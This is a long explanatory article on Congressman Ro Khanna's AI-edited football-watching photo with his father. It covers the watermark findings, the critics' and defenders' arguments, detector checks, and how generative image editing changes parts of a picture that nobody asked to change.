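# Ro Khanna's AI-edited family photo: what happened, what the watermark showed and what the dispute was about

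## The photo, the note and Khanna's explanation

On Saturday 28 November 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a picture on X of himself and his father on a couch, watching the annual football game between Michigan and Ohio State. Other users soon pointed out that parts of the picture looked wrong, and a note calling it AI-generated appeared beneath it. On Sunday morning, Khanna wrote that he had used AI to blur family photographs in the background for privacy, and he posted another version with white boxes over those photographs instead.

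The matter was minor, but it drew national coverage because Khanna may run for president and has often warned about AI, and because people disagreed about whether he had posted a fake or a real photograph with a clumsy edit.

Khanna represents California's 17th congressional district, in Silicon Valley. When he posted the picture, he was openly considering a run for the 2028 Democratic presidential nomination. Earlier in November, former congressman Jamaal Bowman and progressive activist Nomiki Konst had started an organisation called Run Ro to urge him to run, according to VoteWiser's *Far-Left Rep. Ro Khanna Shares a Wholesome Family Moment* (2026), a reprint from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit. Khanna had told Politico that he would decide "sometime over the holidays", according to the Daily Beast's report on the photo, *Dem Rep Clears Up AI Mystery in Photo With Dad* (Hartley,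 2026). On the Sunday he explained the picture, he also told NBC News that "of course" there was room for him in the race even if Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a fellow progressive in the House, ran too. He has called for a federal AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, according to *Indian American Rep. Ro Khanna admits using AI to edit family photo* (Mullick, 2026). In July 2026, he and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the AI Ads Act, a bill against deceptive uses of AI in elections, according to Schiff's office (2026).

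### The picture of 28 November

The caption began, "Watching the Michigan-Ohio State game with my Dad, a huge Wolverines fan," referring to Michigan's team, and continued, "He never misses a game. Tough start." Khanna published the post by 1:24 pm Eastern time, when the Internet Archive saved a copy that the fact-checking organisation Lead Stories linked to in *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026).

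Michigan did start badly. Ohio State led 21–0 at half-time, according to BucksInsider's *Ohio State gains sense of redemption with 45-0 shutout of rival Michigan* (2026), and won 45–0. It was Michigan's third-worst loss ever and its worst since 1889, according to the Associated Press report, Reedy and Herndon's *No. 25 Ohio State routs Michigan 45-0* (2026). A Detroit television station had that report on its website at 4:38 pm, about three hours after Khanna's post, so "Tough start" fits a post written during the game.

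Users focused on the framed family photographs in the room. *Ro Khanna Mocked Over AI-Altered Family Photo* (Smith, 2026), an article on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, said the faces in them looked warped rather than simply blurred. The faces had changed shape, which an ordinary blur would not do. The kind of blur most photo apps offer averages neighbouring pixels inside a chosen area, softening the faces and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

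The television also looked odd. Smith described Michigan players scattered deep in the end zone, some of whom seemed to blend into the lettering on the field. The celebrity news site TMZ, in *Rep. Ro Khanna Admits to Editing Family Photo With A.I* (2026), gave the channel name on the screen as "FOX MID NDON". The wall of the room had five vents, though it looked only inches thick to sceptical users.

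The garbled channel name suggested that software had redrawn more than the frames, since someone trying to protect relatives would have no reason to change a broadcaster's lettering. The strange vent was much weaker evidence, because many houses have strange vents.

Flaws like these appear in both AI-generated images and AI-edited photographs. An AI model makes an AI-generated image without starting from a photograph. Someone types a description of, say, a father, a couch and a football game, and the model draws them. An AI-edited photograph starts as a real photograph, and an AI model then changes part of it. Often the change is a generative edit, in which an image model redraws the picture to follow a written instruction and can disturb things the instruction didn't cover. Since either process can produce warped faces and nonsense lettering, a viewer can't tell from these flaws alone whether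 the picture began as a real photograph.

Khanna's photo exists in three versions. The first is the AI-edited one he posted on 28 November. The second, from 29 November, has white boxes over the framed family photos. The third is the unedited original, which Khanna has not published.

### The Community Note

Other users of X flagged the first picture through a Community Note, though some coverage said X itself had flagged it. Community Notes are corrections or context that users write and rate, and that X shows beneath a post. Hartley explained that a note does not by itself lead the company to remove the post or class it as false.

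The note under Khanna's post read: "This image is AI-generated, as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool." Hartley and the Newsweek report *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note* (Marsden, 2026) both give that wording. The note was in place before Khanna first replied on Sunday.

Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's public verification page, which checks it for OpenAI's provenance signals. These are machine-readable marks that show where a file came from or which tool processed it. One such signal is a watermark, a pattern that software writes into a picture's pixels, too faint for the eye but readable by a matching detector. Google created SynthID, the watermark at issue here, in 2023, and OpenAI now puts it in its images too. Novak (2026) reported in *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna*, an article on the technology site Gizmodo, that users on X had run the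 first picture through OpenAI's page and Google's own checking site, SynthID.com, which identified it as AI.

That answer doesn't show what the AI did. Novak explained that when someone runs a photograph through an AI chatbot, the entire picture may come out with the watermark, however minor the task. A watermark detector can therefore give the same result for an AI-generated image and an AI-edited photograph. The note used the term "AI-generated", which was wrong if Khanna's account is right. Many readers believed the note. Among the early replies that Hartley collected, one user asked why Khanna would generate a picture of himself watching football with his father, and another asked why he had faked it.

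The post spread widely before Khanna said anything more. It had nearly two million views by Sunday morning, according to the Gateway Pundit article that VoteWiser reprinted. Gateway Pundit is hostile to Khanna and the view count keeps rising, so the figure is only a rough guide to the post's reach. The note was still up, with the same wording, when Novak's article came out on Monday evening, well over a day after Khanna had explained himself.

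### Two replies on Sunday morning

In his first reply, Khanna confirmed that "we used AI to blur out one of the family pictures" for privacy. He added, "But my Dad and I did watch most of the blowout", although his father, a huge Wolverines fan, had been "tempted to turn off the TV at halftime", when Michigan trailed 21-0.

Users replied that other parts of the picture also seemed altered. TMZ listed the channel name and the wall with the vents among the details that had bothered them.

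Khanna then posted again, no later than 9:35 am Eastern time, according to the Internet Archive's copy. "Yes I used AI to blur some family photos and protect privacy," he wrote, meaning privacy on social media. He included the second picture, which he described as "the original picture with just those photos blocked out". He added, "And yes the vent is really like that", and wished everyone a happy Thanksgiving.

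Khanna wrote "we" in his first account and "I" in his second, so it is unclear whether he made the edit himself or someone else, such as a relative or an aide, did it for him. He also first admitted to a change in "one of the family pictures" and later to changes in "some family photos". The later wording is closer to what the first picture shows. Novak found two framed photos distorted past recognition and a third missing, so the first reply understated the edit.

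It is harder to say why the explanation changed. Khanna may have used "we" and "one" loosely, as people often do in a quick answer on a holiday weekend, and he corrected the number himself within hours. A reader inclined to distrust him will notice that he raised the number only after people had complained about more of the picture. The wording is consistent with both readings. The replies agree on the main points, since in both Khanna admitted to using AI and gave privacy as the reason.

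Khanna did not name the tool in either reply, or give the prompt that he or someone else had typed into it. Novak remarked that the prompt was unclear. Privacy would explain the frames, and the vents were not an error if Khanna is right about them. But he did not explain the players in the end zone or the scrambled channel name on the television, the details that had made people doubt the whole scene.

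His description of the second picture also needs care, because the picture is the original with boxes laid over it, and nobody could examine the unedited photograph from what he had posted. The admission made matters worse for some readers, "fueling doubts about the image itself", in the words of *Ro Khanna's Game-Day Photo Raises AI Questions* (2026), a short item on the politics site Political Wire.

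### From Sunday noon to 1 December

By midday on Sunday the story had spread beyond X. The Daily Beast published Hartley's article at 12:05 pm Eastern time, and TMZ followed about twenty minutes later. Hartley wrote that Khanna had "fessed up" to using AI to "doctor" a photo, while TMZ described the same admission as setting the record straight. In their headlines, The Gateway Pundit called the picture "AI Generated", TMZ referred to editing, and Smith, that afternoon, called it an "AI-Altered" photo. Most of the coverage, then, accepted Khanna's account that the picture was based on a real photograph, even where it mocked him.

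CNN anchor Jake Tapper had defended Khanna by the time Smith's article appeared at four o'clock. Tapper said he had asked Khanna for the original file. Mullick reported the next day that Tapper had checked the file, found no OpenAI signals in it, and thought it appeared authentic. Newsweek had emailed Khanna's office for comment, but Marsden's report included no reply.

Lead Stories published its fact-check on Tuesday 1 December. Its writer, Ed Payne, put both pictures through OpenAI's verification tool, which detected a SynthID watermark in the first picture and none in the second. Payne concluded that the watermark came from a privacy edit, not from AI generating the image. The privacy explanation rests on Khanna's own statement, as Payne makes clear in the article, although the headline presents it as fact. The tests show only that OpenAI's software had processed the first picture and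 that the second had no detectable watermark.

Khanna, his office and X appear to have added nothing in public since then.

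## What critics and defenders argued

On Saturday, people on X accused Khanna of faking the whole scene. The criticism changed after he admitted to an edit. Smith at Legal Insurrection stressed that Khanna had altered a picture with AI days after warning about AI. Novak accepted that the photograph was real but thought an elected official should have known better than to put it through an AI tool. Khanna said he had wanted to protect his family's privacy, and his defenders could cite Jake Tapper's report that the original file looked authentic.

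### The accusation of fakery

Before Khanna replied, the picture's flaws and the Community Note were decent evidence for this accusation. His possible run for president also suggested a motive. One user, in a reply that Hartley quoted, called it "peak comedy" to generate an image to show "that you're just a totally normal guy".

The Gateway Pundit took the same position in the article that VoteWiser reprinted. It called the post an attempt to share "a wholesome family moment" and wrote that the picture "purports to show" Khanna beside his father. It then discussed his presidential hopes and quoted him as saying he was "going around the country seeing whether the message will resonate".

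Watching football with your father over Thanksgiving weekend is an ordinary part of American family life, so the scene would suit a politician who wanted to seem like everyone else. If Khanna had invented it, that would have been plainly wrong, because his caption stated as fact that he was watching the game with his father, and an AI-generated image would have been false evidence for that.

The accusation is weakest on motive. Users fairly asked why Khanna would fake the photo, since a man sitting beside his father in front of a football game can simply take one. Faking it would make sense only if one of them was somewhere else. The accusation therefore amounts to a claim that the two men did not watch the game together, and the accusers offered no evidence for that beyond the picture itself.

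### The accusation of hypocrisy

Smith reminded readers that Khanna represents Silicon Valley and "had warned Americans about the dangers of AI just three days earlier". This complaint does not depend on the scene being fake, because Khanna had admitted using AI on the picture and nobody disputed that he had warned about AI.

The strongest argument against Khanna is about the example he set. He asks Americans to be wary of AI and Congress to regulate it, so his followers could reasonably expect him to keep it out of what looks like a family snapshot, or at least to mention it. He mentioned it only after other users had caught him. If one of the best-known critics of the AI industry doesn't think an altered picture needs an explanation, he will find it harder to persuade others that it does.

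Outlets other than conservative sites also linked the picture to Khanna's politics. Mullick wrote that the incident drew attention partly because of Khanna's position on AI. Hartley, at the liberal-leaning Daily Beast, wrote that Khanna had "previously criticized the use of AI", citing a post from the week before in which he said that people should not "surrender our autonomy to govern ourselves" to "AI systems or tech billionaires". Smith was probably referring to the same post.

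Hartley's example doesn't quite fit her description, though. In that post, Khanna objected to handing over self-government, which is very different from objecting to the use of AI. Whether he was a hypocrite depends on what he had objected to elsewhere.

### Khanna's record on AI

Khanna's gravest warnings are about people losing control of AI. On 20 September 2026 Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, appeared on the Sunday interview programme Face the Nation. He had written to Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, urging them to follow American firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic and slow the advance of AI until society had developed guardrails. "Winning an AI war is like winning a nuclear war," he said, according to CBS News' transcript, *Rep. Ro Khanna on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026). He named two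 dangers, "either the loss of control or misuse", and said the Chinese companies had taken no action on either.

Nine days later, Khanna was preparing a broad bill to regulate the AI industry, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). The bill would include a temporary ban on recursive AI, meaning AI that helps build better versions of itself.

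In a June interview with the economist Paul Krugman, *Catching Up With Ro Khanna* (2026), Khanna explained why he wants a federal AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. He said that technology executives call AI the most important invention since fire, and that the United States already has federal agencies for electricity and nuclear power. He asked why, "on your own terms", AI should be an exception.

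Much of that interview was about money and work. Khanna said AI had enriched "tech lords and tech billionaires" and made ordinary Americans anxious. He wanted the government to tax agentic AI, software that carries out tasks by itself, more heavily than human workers. He also wanted a federal jobs programme costing about $50 billion a year, funded by a tax on tokens, the units in which companies buy the output of AI models. He wanted employees to have more say over layoffs, and people to stay involved in decisions in areas like healthcare and personal finance. He recalled telling students in a commencement speech at Suffolk University that AI was "not doing your generation a good service".

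Conservative writers had noticed the same emphasis before the photo appeared. In *Ro Khanna Says You Can't Trust Tech Billionaires*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) contrasted Khanna's criticism of the billionaires with President Trump's AI accord, which Bolt presented as a way to make companies compete on safety. That dispute was about who should control AI companies and had little to do with photo editing.

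Khanna's clearest commitment against deception is the AI Ads Act, which would prohibit "fraudulent misrepresentation" of candidates through AI-generated content, according to *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

On the morning of his eldest son's wedding in May, which he had said he would miss, Trump posted an AI-generated image of Khanna in a sheep costume with vampire teeth. Khanna replied by congratulating Donald Trump Jr on his wedding and added, "Sorry for distracting your Dad with this important work." A caption in The Daily Beast's *Trump Nemesis Roasts Him Over AI Post With Wedding Dig* (2026) called the reply a dig at the president's use of AI, but Khanna didn't mention AI. He was mocking Trump for missing the wedding and spending the morning on insults, and the joke didn't depend on how the image was made.

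Khanna has also talked openly about using AI himself. Elon Musk had threatened to sue him over his criticism of Musk's cuts to American foreign aid. When Krugman asked how much of a burden the threat was, Khanna replied, partly joking, "I put it into Grok to see how strong a case Elon has." Grok is the chatbot of Musk's own AI company, and Khanna said its answer was that Musk's case was weak.

He took a similar view of other people's use of AI at a round table with workers, which Russell and Hirschfeld-Kroen filmed for the media outlet More Perfect Union. A software engineer said AI had given him more work. Khanna asked whether he was being paid more for it, and the engineer said no. When Khanna asked who was benefiting, another worker said the chief executive was, and Khanna replied, "That's the whole problem."

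### Whether he broke a rule of his own

Khanna is a hypocrite in the relevant sense if he broke a rule he sets for other people. If his rule is that people should avoid AI, or that politicians should keep it out of what they publish, then he broke it on 28 November and the charge is right. If he objects only to losing control of AI, to letting a few people gather power through it and to deceiving people with it, then he can use it to hide some family photos without breaking any rule, provided he wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

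His record fits the narrower rule much better. In these statements, he never told people not to use AI for ordinary tasks. Even the comparison with the Food and Drug Administration fits that rule, because the agency decides which medicines companies may sell, and people can support it and still take medicine.

The token tax is the best evidence on the other side. Khanna told Krugman that it would "disincentivize automation" as well as raise money. A tax on every token would presumably make editing a photograph with AI slightly more expensive, so he does want to discourage some use of the technology. But he presented the tax as a way to correct a system that taxes labour but not machines. People who support a petrol tax still drive, and few would call them hypocrites unless they had also said that driving was wrong.

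Critics could instead object that Khanna distrusts the billionaires who control AI, yet the watermark indicates that he or someone helping him used OpenAI's software. This would be a good objection if he had called for a boycott, but he proposes taxes and regulation, and he made his case against tech billionaires on X, which Musk controls.

The harder question is whether Khanna deceived people. He named "misuse" as one of the two dangers of AI, and a critic could say that passing off an altered picture as a snapshot is a small misuse. Mullick took him to mean mainly cybersecurity and public safety, but Khanna's bill with Schiff shows that he also objects to political deception. If the picture had been AI-generated, he would have used AI to deceive the public about himself, and the charge would hold even on the narrower reading of "misuse".

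The case is much weaker if the photograph was only edited with AI. If Khanna is telling the truth, his caption was accurate and the picture showed how he really spent the afternoon. It misled viewers about the background, and perhaps about whether it had been altered. Some people will think the possible deception about editing matters, and they might add that he mentioned Grok freely when it made a good joke but kept quiet about the photo edit until users complained. But their argument is then that public figures should disclose such edits, which would apply equally to a politician who had never mentioned AI.

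Many of the people who brought up his warnings may also have just been enjoying the irony, without making a stricter charge. A congressman from Silicon Valley warned about AI and then embarrassed himself with it within days, which is funny whether or not he broke a rule. The episode may also have hurt his credibility somewhat, since voters could wonder how well he understands the technology he wants to regulate. Novak made a version of that complaint without accusing him of hypocrisy.

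### Novak's complaint about carelessness

Novak wrote that "the photo was real", but he thought Khanna could easily have avoided the trouble and that "our elected representatives should know better". He argued that people increasingly use AI chatbots for small edits they could make with older tools, and that once a picture carries the watermark, it is "incredibly hard to convince people your image is real".

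Khanna's second picture supports this. The white boxes were a simple alternative that he could have used from the start, and he switched to them as soon as people complained.

How much he should have known about watermarks is less clear. Novak pointed out that the same thing had recently happened to Olivia Reingold, a reporter for The Free Press. She had posted a photograph from a candidate's election-night event, and other users had found a watermark in it. She replied that she had used ChatGPT only to brighten and sharpen the picture. A congressman who writes AI legislation, or at least someone on his staff, might have learned from a case like that. On the other hand, Google had opened its public checking site only in September, and many people who ask a chatbot to tidy up a photograph don't know that it may leave a watermark.

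The visible damage is harder to excuse, because a careful look before posting would probably have caught it, even without any knowledge of watermarks. Khanna had told Krugman in June that "you and I usually check things before we say something definitively", and had criticised Musk for not doing so. He was talking about factual claims, but a politician who prides himself on checking things could have checked the photo too.

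Other politicians have made worse mistakes. In January 2026, Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois showed an AI-enhanced image on the Senate floor while condemning the killing of US citizens by federal immigration officers. The image had several distortions, including an agent with no head, SpaceDaily reported. Durbin's office said that it had used a photo already circulating widely online, and that staff had not realised in time that it was edited.

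Durbin's mistake mattered more, because he was speaking about people's deaths and using the image to support a demand for accountability. But his staff didn't know that AI had altered the image, an excuse Khanna lacks. Khanna has said that he or someone with him used AI on purpose, so he had more reason to look closely at the result.

One could object that Novak puts too much blame on the person who edits a picture. Khanna didn't write the note that called his picture AI-generated, and whoever did could have described the picture more accurately. Still, Novak was giving advice as much as assigning blame. He expected more cases like this one and thought the best remedy was to tell people what AI tools do to their pictures.

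### The defence that the edit was harmless

Khanna says he was hiding family photos from the public and that the rest of the story was true, including that he watched the game with his father. People often cover a face or a house number before they post a picture, and they aren't usually expected to announce it. The framed photos were irrelevant to the point of the post. When people asked about the edit, he admitted to it within a day and posted a version without the AI changes.

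Khanna also has more reason than most people to be careful about his family, although he hasn't made this argument himself. He told Krugman that Musk had called for him to be imprisoned and threatened to sue him, in front of 240 million followers. The president had also attacked him repeatedly on social media. A politician with opponents like these could sensibly keep relatives out of a post that strangers would study closely.

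Tapper's check of the original file gave this defence some support from outside Khanna's circle. Mullick wrote that it helped to establish that the family gathering was real. Lead Stories also sided with Khanna on whether the picture was AI-generated. Neither finding is relevant to whether Khanna should have disclosed the edit, for example in the caption.

Critics can accept Khanna's motive and still doubt that the result was harmless. He meant to hide some photos, but the picture he posted had visible errors elsewhere, and many people spent the weekend wondering whether the scene had happened. Mullick thought transparency was especially important when officials share pictures that "appear to document real-life events". Khanna's defenders might reply that the wording of the Community Note caused much of the confusion. Both sides are probably right, because there would have been no note without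 the edit, and a better note would have done less damage to his reputation.

### Where they disagree

Only the accusation of fakery contradicts Khanna's account. Whether it is true depends on whether the first picture was made from a real photograph of Khanna and his father. Everyone else in the dispute could agree that it was. Smith could accept that Khanna wanted privacy and still find his silence about AI inconsistent. Novak accepted that privacy was Khanna's motive but still thought he had been foolish.

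A second factual question, which has had less attention, is whether Khanna noticed before posting the picture that AI had changed more than the framed photos. If he didn't, he was careless. If he did, the edit is harder to describe as a simple privacy measure, because he knowingly gave the public a distorted view of the room. He hasn't said whether he noticed, and his two replies don't settle the question.

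The rest of the disagreement is moral. People differ on whether a politician should tell the public when AI has changed a picture's background but not its meaning, and whether Khanna has a greater duty to do so because he campaigns on AI. Little in his record suggests that he broke his own rules, but one can reasonably hold a lawmaker who wants to regulate a technology to a higher standard when he uses it. People who agree that he meant no harm may still disagree about how much to blame him for a mistake he could have caught by looking at the picture.

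## Whether the scene was real, and why the edit changed so much

The photograph was very probably real. Khanna sent the original file to Jake Tapper, who said it checked out, and neither Lead Stories nor Novak found any sign of AI in the second picture. This is not proof, because Khanna has not published the original file and AI detectors can miss AI-generated images. The errors in the first picture also fit his account, because image models often change details without being asked.

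### The checks

By 9:45 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday, Tapper had written that Khanna had sent him the photo from before the AI edit and that "it checks out". He also posted a screenshot from OpenAI's verification tool with the result "No OpenAI signals detected", according to Raw Story's *Dem 2028 hopeful slapped with brutal online pile-on* (2026). OpenAI warns users that content with this result "may still have been AI-generated" by other means.

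The screenshot is the only method Tapper showed. Phones usually store the time and the camera model with a photo, which would have been good evidence of when someone took it, but he didn't mention either in the post that Raw Story quoted. He checked the photo independently, but he relied on a file that Khanna gave him.

Ed Payne of Lead Stories, whose test with the same tool found a watermark only in the first picture, also ran the second through a detector from Hive, a content-moderation software company. The detector is a classifier, a program that estimates from a picture's general appearance whether AI made it, so it doesn't depend on a watermark. It rated the second picture "not likely to contain AI-generated or deepfake content".

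Payne gave no Hive result for the first picture, which AI had certainly altered. If Hive's detector had not flagged that picture either, its result for the second would mean little.

Other classifiers have made that mistake. Novak (2026), in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, tested some on widely shared pictures of the president. ZeroGPT rated an image "93% real", and imagedetector.com also called it real, with "high" confidence, but SynthID.com found OpenAI's watermark in the same pictures. Hive's detector may be better than those two, but its result adds only a little to the case for Khanna.

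A missing watermark is weak evidence too. OpenAI says its tool might find nothing in a file that its software has processed, because the file may have been made before OpenAI introduced the signals, or with a product that doesn't add them. Compression, cropping or further editing may also have damaged the watermark. And the tool isn't designed to detect output from other companies' models.

Khanna had also uploaded the first picture to X, and its watermark survived. If he had made the second picture by laying white boxes over the first, the watermark would probably have survived again, and Payne would have found it. So the second picture very likely came from a different file, as Khanna said.

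That file could still be a fake from another company's model. Google's models are an unlikely source, because the detectors Novak tried also didn't flag the second picture. Those probably included SynthID.com, which reads both Google's and OpenAI's watermarks. But some other image models leave no mark that either site can read.

If the scene were fake, Khanna or a helper would have had to generate a convincing image with one of those models, put it through OpenAI's software, which added a watermark and visible errors, and post the damaged version. Khanna would then have had to send the clean fake to a CNN anchor. This is possible, but nobody has offered any evidence for it, and someone with a convincing, unmarked fake would have had no reason to post a worse one.

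The clean results for the original file and the second picture shouldn't count as two separate findings, though. If Khanna is telling the truth, both are the same photograph, so a detector could make the same error on both.

None of these checks shows when the photograph was taken either. If the television screen in the second picture is clear enough, someone could find out without Khanna's help by matching the play on it to a recording of the game. His caption fits the score that afternoon, so the doubt about the date is minor.

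### Comparing the two pictures

Novak's comparison showed that AI distorted two of the framed photos and deleted a third. Khanna called the edit blurring, but Tapper wrote that Khanna had used AI to "remove" photos.

One photo is missing from the edited image and two are still there but blurred, so neither a request to remove the photos nor a request to blur them would explain the whole result. The model may have followed either request unevenly, or Khanna may have typed something else.

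Some of the oddities that users complained about had nothing to do with AI. The vent is also in the second picture, as Khanna said. The Fox News contributor Joe Concha asked why the two men were sitting at an angle when part of the sofa faced the screen, but where they sat doesn't depend on how Khanna hid the frames.

Raw Story also listed complaints about a stair rail that bends at a strange angle, football players with missing limbs and the channel name "FOX MID NDON". Novak's article covers only the frames, but readers can check the other details by comparing the two posts. Any flaw that appears in both pictures was in the photograph before the edit, and the AI edit caused any that appear only in the first.

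The channel name almost certainly came from the edit, but the bend in the rail could be real, because some staircases do bend. The players are harder to judge because a photograph of fast play on a television across the room is often smeared, and a player's arm can disappear even without AI editing. Defenders also normally stand in the end zone when the other team is about to score, and Ohio State scored often that day. But Smith noticed players blending into the lettering, which looks more like a model's mistake.

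### What an ordinary blur does

An ordinary blur could not have caused these errors, and the arithmetic shows why. Take a single row of pixels. Let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i before the blur and yᵢ its brightness afterwards. Inside the area that the user has selected, the software calculates

yᵢ = Σₖ wₖ xᵢ₊ₖ

Here k runs over the pixel and its near neighbours, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. Each new pixel is a weighted average of those old pixels. Outside the selected area, yᵢ = xᵢ, so the pixels don't change.

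A simple version gives half the weight to the pixel itself and a quarter to the neighbour on each side:

yᵢ = ¼xᵢ₋₁ + ½xᵢ + ¼xᵢ₊₁

Suppose a row of five pixels has the values 40, 80, 200, 120 and 60, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the user selects only the middle three.

| Pixel | Before | Calculation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | outside the selected area | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | ¼ × 40 + ½ × 80 + ¼ × 200 | 100 |
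| 3 | 200 | ¼ × 80 + ½ × 200 + ¼ × 120 | 150 |
| 4 | 120 | ¼ × 200 + ½ × 120 + ¼ × 60 | 125 |
| 5 | 60 | outside the selected area | 60 |

Before the blur, the three selected pixels ranged from 80 to 200. Afterwards they ranged from 100 to 150, so the contrast between them was much lower and the edges looked soft. Photo apps use the same principle, but they average many more pixels, in two dimensions and separately for red, green and blue.

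An ordinary blur averages pixel values, and an average always lies between the lowest and highest values that go into it. A blur therefore can't draw a new nose or letter, or delete a framed photo and fill in the wall behind it. It also leaves a television elsewhere in the room unchanged, apart from slight losses when the app saves the file.

### How a generative edit works

Suppose someone uploads a photograph to an AI chatbot and types "blur the family photos in the background". The software first converts the photograph's pixels into tokens, which here are short lists of numbers that each describe a small patch of the picture. This encoding preserves the main shapes and colours but loses some fine detail. The software also converts the instruction into tokens.

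Next, the model produces tokens for a new picture. Many image models start from random noise and refine it in steps until it fits both the instruction and the original. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026), a paper on keeping edits local, explains that two such models, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, put the original's tokens in one sequence with the new picture's tokens and process them together. The model can therefore refer to the original throughout. It has learned that the new picture should usually match the original wherever the instruction doesn't ask for a change, but it reproduces those parts approximately instead of copying the pixels.

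Finally, the software decodes the new tokens into pixels. This step produces every pixel in the result, including those in parts of the room that nobody wanted to change.

Large objects such as a sofa usually survive this well because they cover many patches and stay recognizable even if their texture shifts slightly. A channel name on a television across the room covers very few patches, and a small error can turn one letter into another. Faces in framed photos and distant football players have the same problem. Where the model has too little detail, it fills the gap with something plausible, so one would expect letters that don't spell anything, like "FOX MID NDON."

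OpenAI's image models are closed, so outsiders can't inspect how they work in as much detail. But OpenAI acknowledges in its developer guide, *Image generation*, that its models "can still struggle with precise text placement and clarity".

The guide also explains that when a developer connects a chat model to OpenAI's image tool, the chat model automatically rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it. By default, the chat model also chooses whether to edit the existing picture or generate a new one. If Khanna's chatbot worked the same way, the image model may have received a different instruction from the one he typed.

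An AI assistant can also blur a photograph by writing a few lines of code that apply an ordinary blur. That would have smoothed the framed photos and left the rest of the room unchanged, so the first picture was not made that way.

### Why masks don't always help

One way to limit an edit is to give the software a mask, an extra image that marks which area to change. The most reliable method is to let the model redraw whatever it likes and then put the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask. If xᵢ is the original pixel, yᵢ is the model's new one, and mᵢ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, the final pixel is

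zᵢ = mᵢyᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ

Outside the mask, mᵢ is 0 and zᵢ equals xᵢ exactly. A mask around the frames would have left the television unchanged.

OpenAI's current image models apply masks less strictly, more like an added instruction about where to make the change. According to OpenAI's guide, masking is "entirely prompt-based", and the model "may not follow its exact shape with complete precision".

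Users of an earlier model, gpt-image-1, complained about this on OpenAI's developer forum. In the thread *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, someone replied that the model regenerated the whole image and redrew the unmasked part as closely as it could. OpenAI's support account confirmed a "known limitation" in *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*, and added that masks worked as expected with the older DALL·E 2. In *Gpt-image-1 problems with mask edits*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff warned that an edit could "sometimes regenerate most of the image" and that the model handled masks in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. The channel name on a television might be only a few blocks wide in a photograph of a whole living room.

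The forum posts are only indirect evidence about Khanna's picture, because he probably used a newer model. The first picture has a watermark, and OpenAI doesn't add such provenance signals to pictures that developers make with gpt-image-1 through its API. The newer models also offer more control. OpenAI recommends one version of GPT-Image-2.5 for work "where editing precision matters most", and its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a transparent overlay that users can draw on to guide an edit. But the warning about masks is in the guide to GPT-Image-2.5, so OpenAI had not solved the problem with that model.

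Nothing suggests that Khanna used a mask at all. Most people who want a chatbot to edit a family photo just type a request.

### How much editing models change by mistake

Researchers have measured these unwanted changes. Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaintBench*, gave 11 image-editing models 1,920 tasks on pictures of coloured shapes, such as deleting a shape or moving it 50 pixels to the right. Each task had only one correct answer, so they could compare the results with it pixel by pixel. For each picture, they calculated

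score = CE / (CE + IE + IP)

CE is the number of pixels the model correctly changed. IE is the number it should have changed but got wrong, and IP is the number it should have left alone but altered.

Suppose an instruction requires a change to 1,000 pixels. The model gets 900 of them right but also alters 2,000 pixels elsewhere. Its score is 900 / 3,000, or 30%, even though it made 90% of the requested changes correctly.

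The best model, Google's Nano Banana 2, scored 17.1% on average, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 16.3%. Both did better at removing shapes, the task closest to hiding a framed photo, where GPT-Image-2 had the highest score, 50.6%.

The models also changed far more of the picture than they needed to, especially when the target was small. Xu and colleagues found that the changed area was one to eight times the size of the target for the largest targets, and 50 to 1,400 times for the smallest. In a picture of about a million pixels, a ratio of 1,400 is possible only if the target is smaller than about 750 pixels, or a square 27 pixels wide. Framed photos in the background of a living room are bigger than that, but still small compared with the whole picture.

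These figures make the models look worse than most users would find them. The test used coloured shapes rather than family photographs, and the researchers scored each pixel at eleven levels of strictness, the strictest of which required an exact colour match. Many of the changes they counted would be hard to see.

OpenAI's models have done much better on tests that judge the overall result. In *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.929 on an editing test that covered both following the instruction and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. The best earlier method scored 0.572. In *MIEScore* (2026), people rated pictures from 12 models, and GPT-Image-2 ranked first or close to it on most tasks.

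*GIE-Bench* (2025) helps explain the gap. It measured how well models preserved the areas they were supposed to leave alone, both in meaning and in exact pixels, and GPT-Image-1 did better on meaning. Khanna's first picture shows the same pattern. It still had two men, a sofa and a football game, but the small details were wrong.

The damage can also vary from one request to the next. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) found that Qwen-Image-Edit usually followed instructions closely, but for a few prompts it regenerated the scene, changing most of the image. A user who has edited several photos without trouble may therefore not expect a bad result from the next one.

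Repeated edits make a picture worse, because each new version starts from the errors in the last. *ACEdit* (2026) reports a test of ten edits in a row, in which an AI judge rated the pictures from 1 to 5, with higher scores for fewer unrequested changes. The unmodified model scored 3.03, and the researchers' improved method scored 3.85. If Khanna or a helper put the picture through the AI several times to get the frames right, the television could have become more garbled each time. He didn't say in either of his replies how many attempts there were.

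### The unknown product and prompt

The watermark points to OpenAI's software, but Khanna has not said which product or prompt he used. OpenAI designed the verification tool to recognise files from ChatGPT, its programming interface for developers and its coding tool, Codex. ChatGPT is the most likely of these for a family photo, but Khanna could also have used another company's app that runs on OpenAI's models. The signals in the picture contain no information about the user or the prompt.

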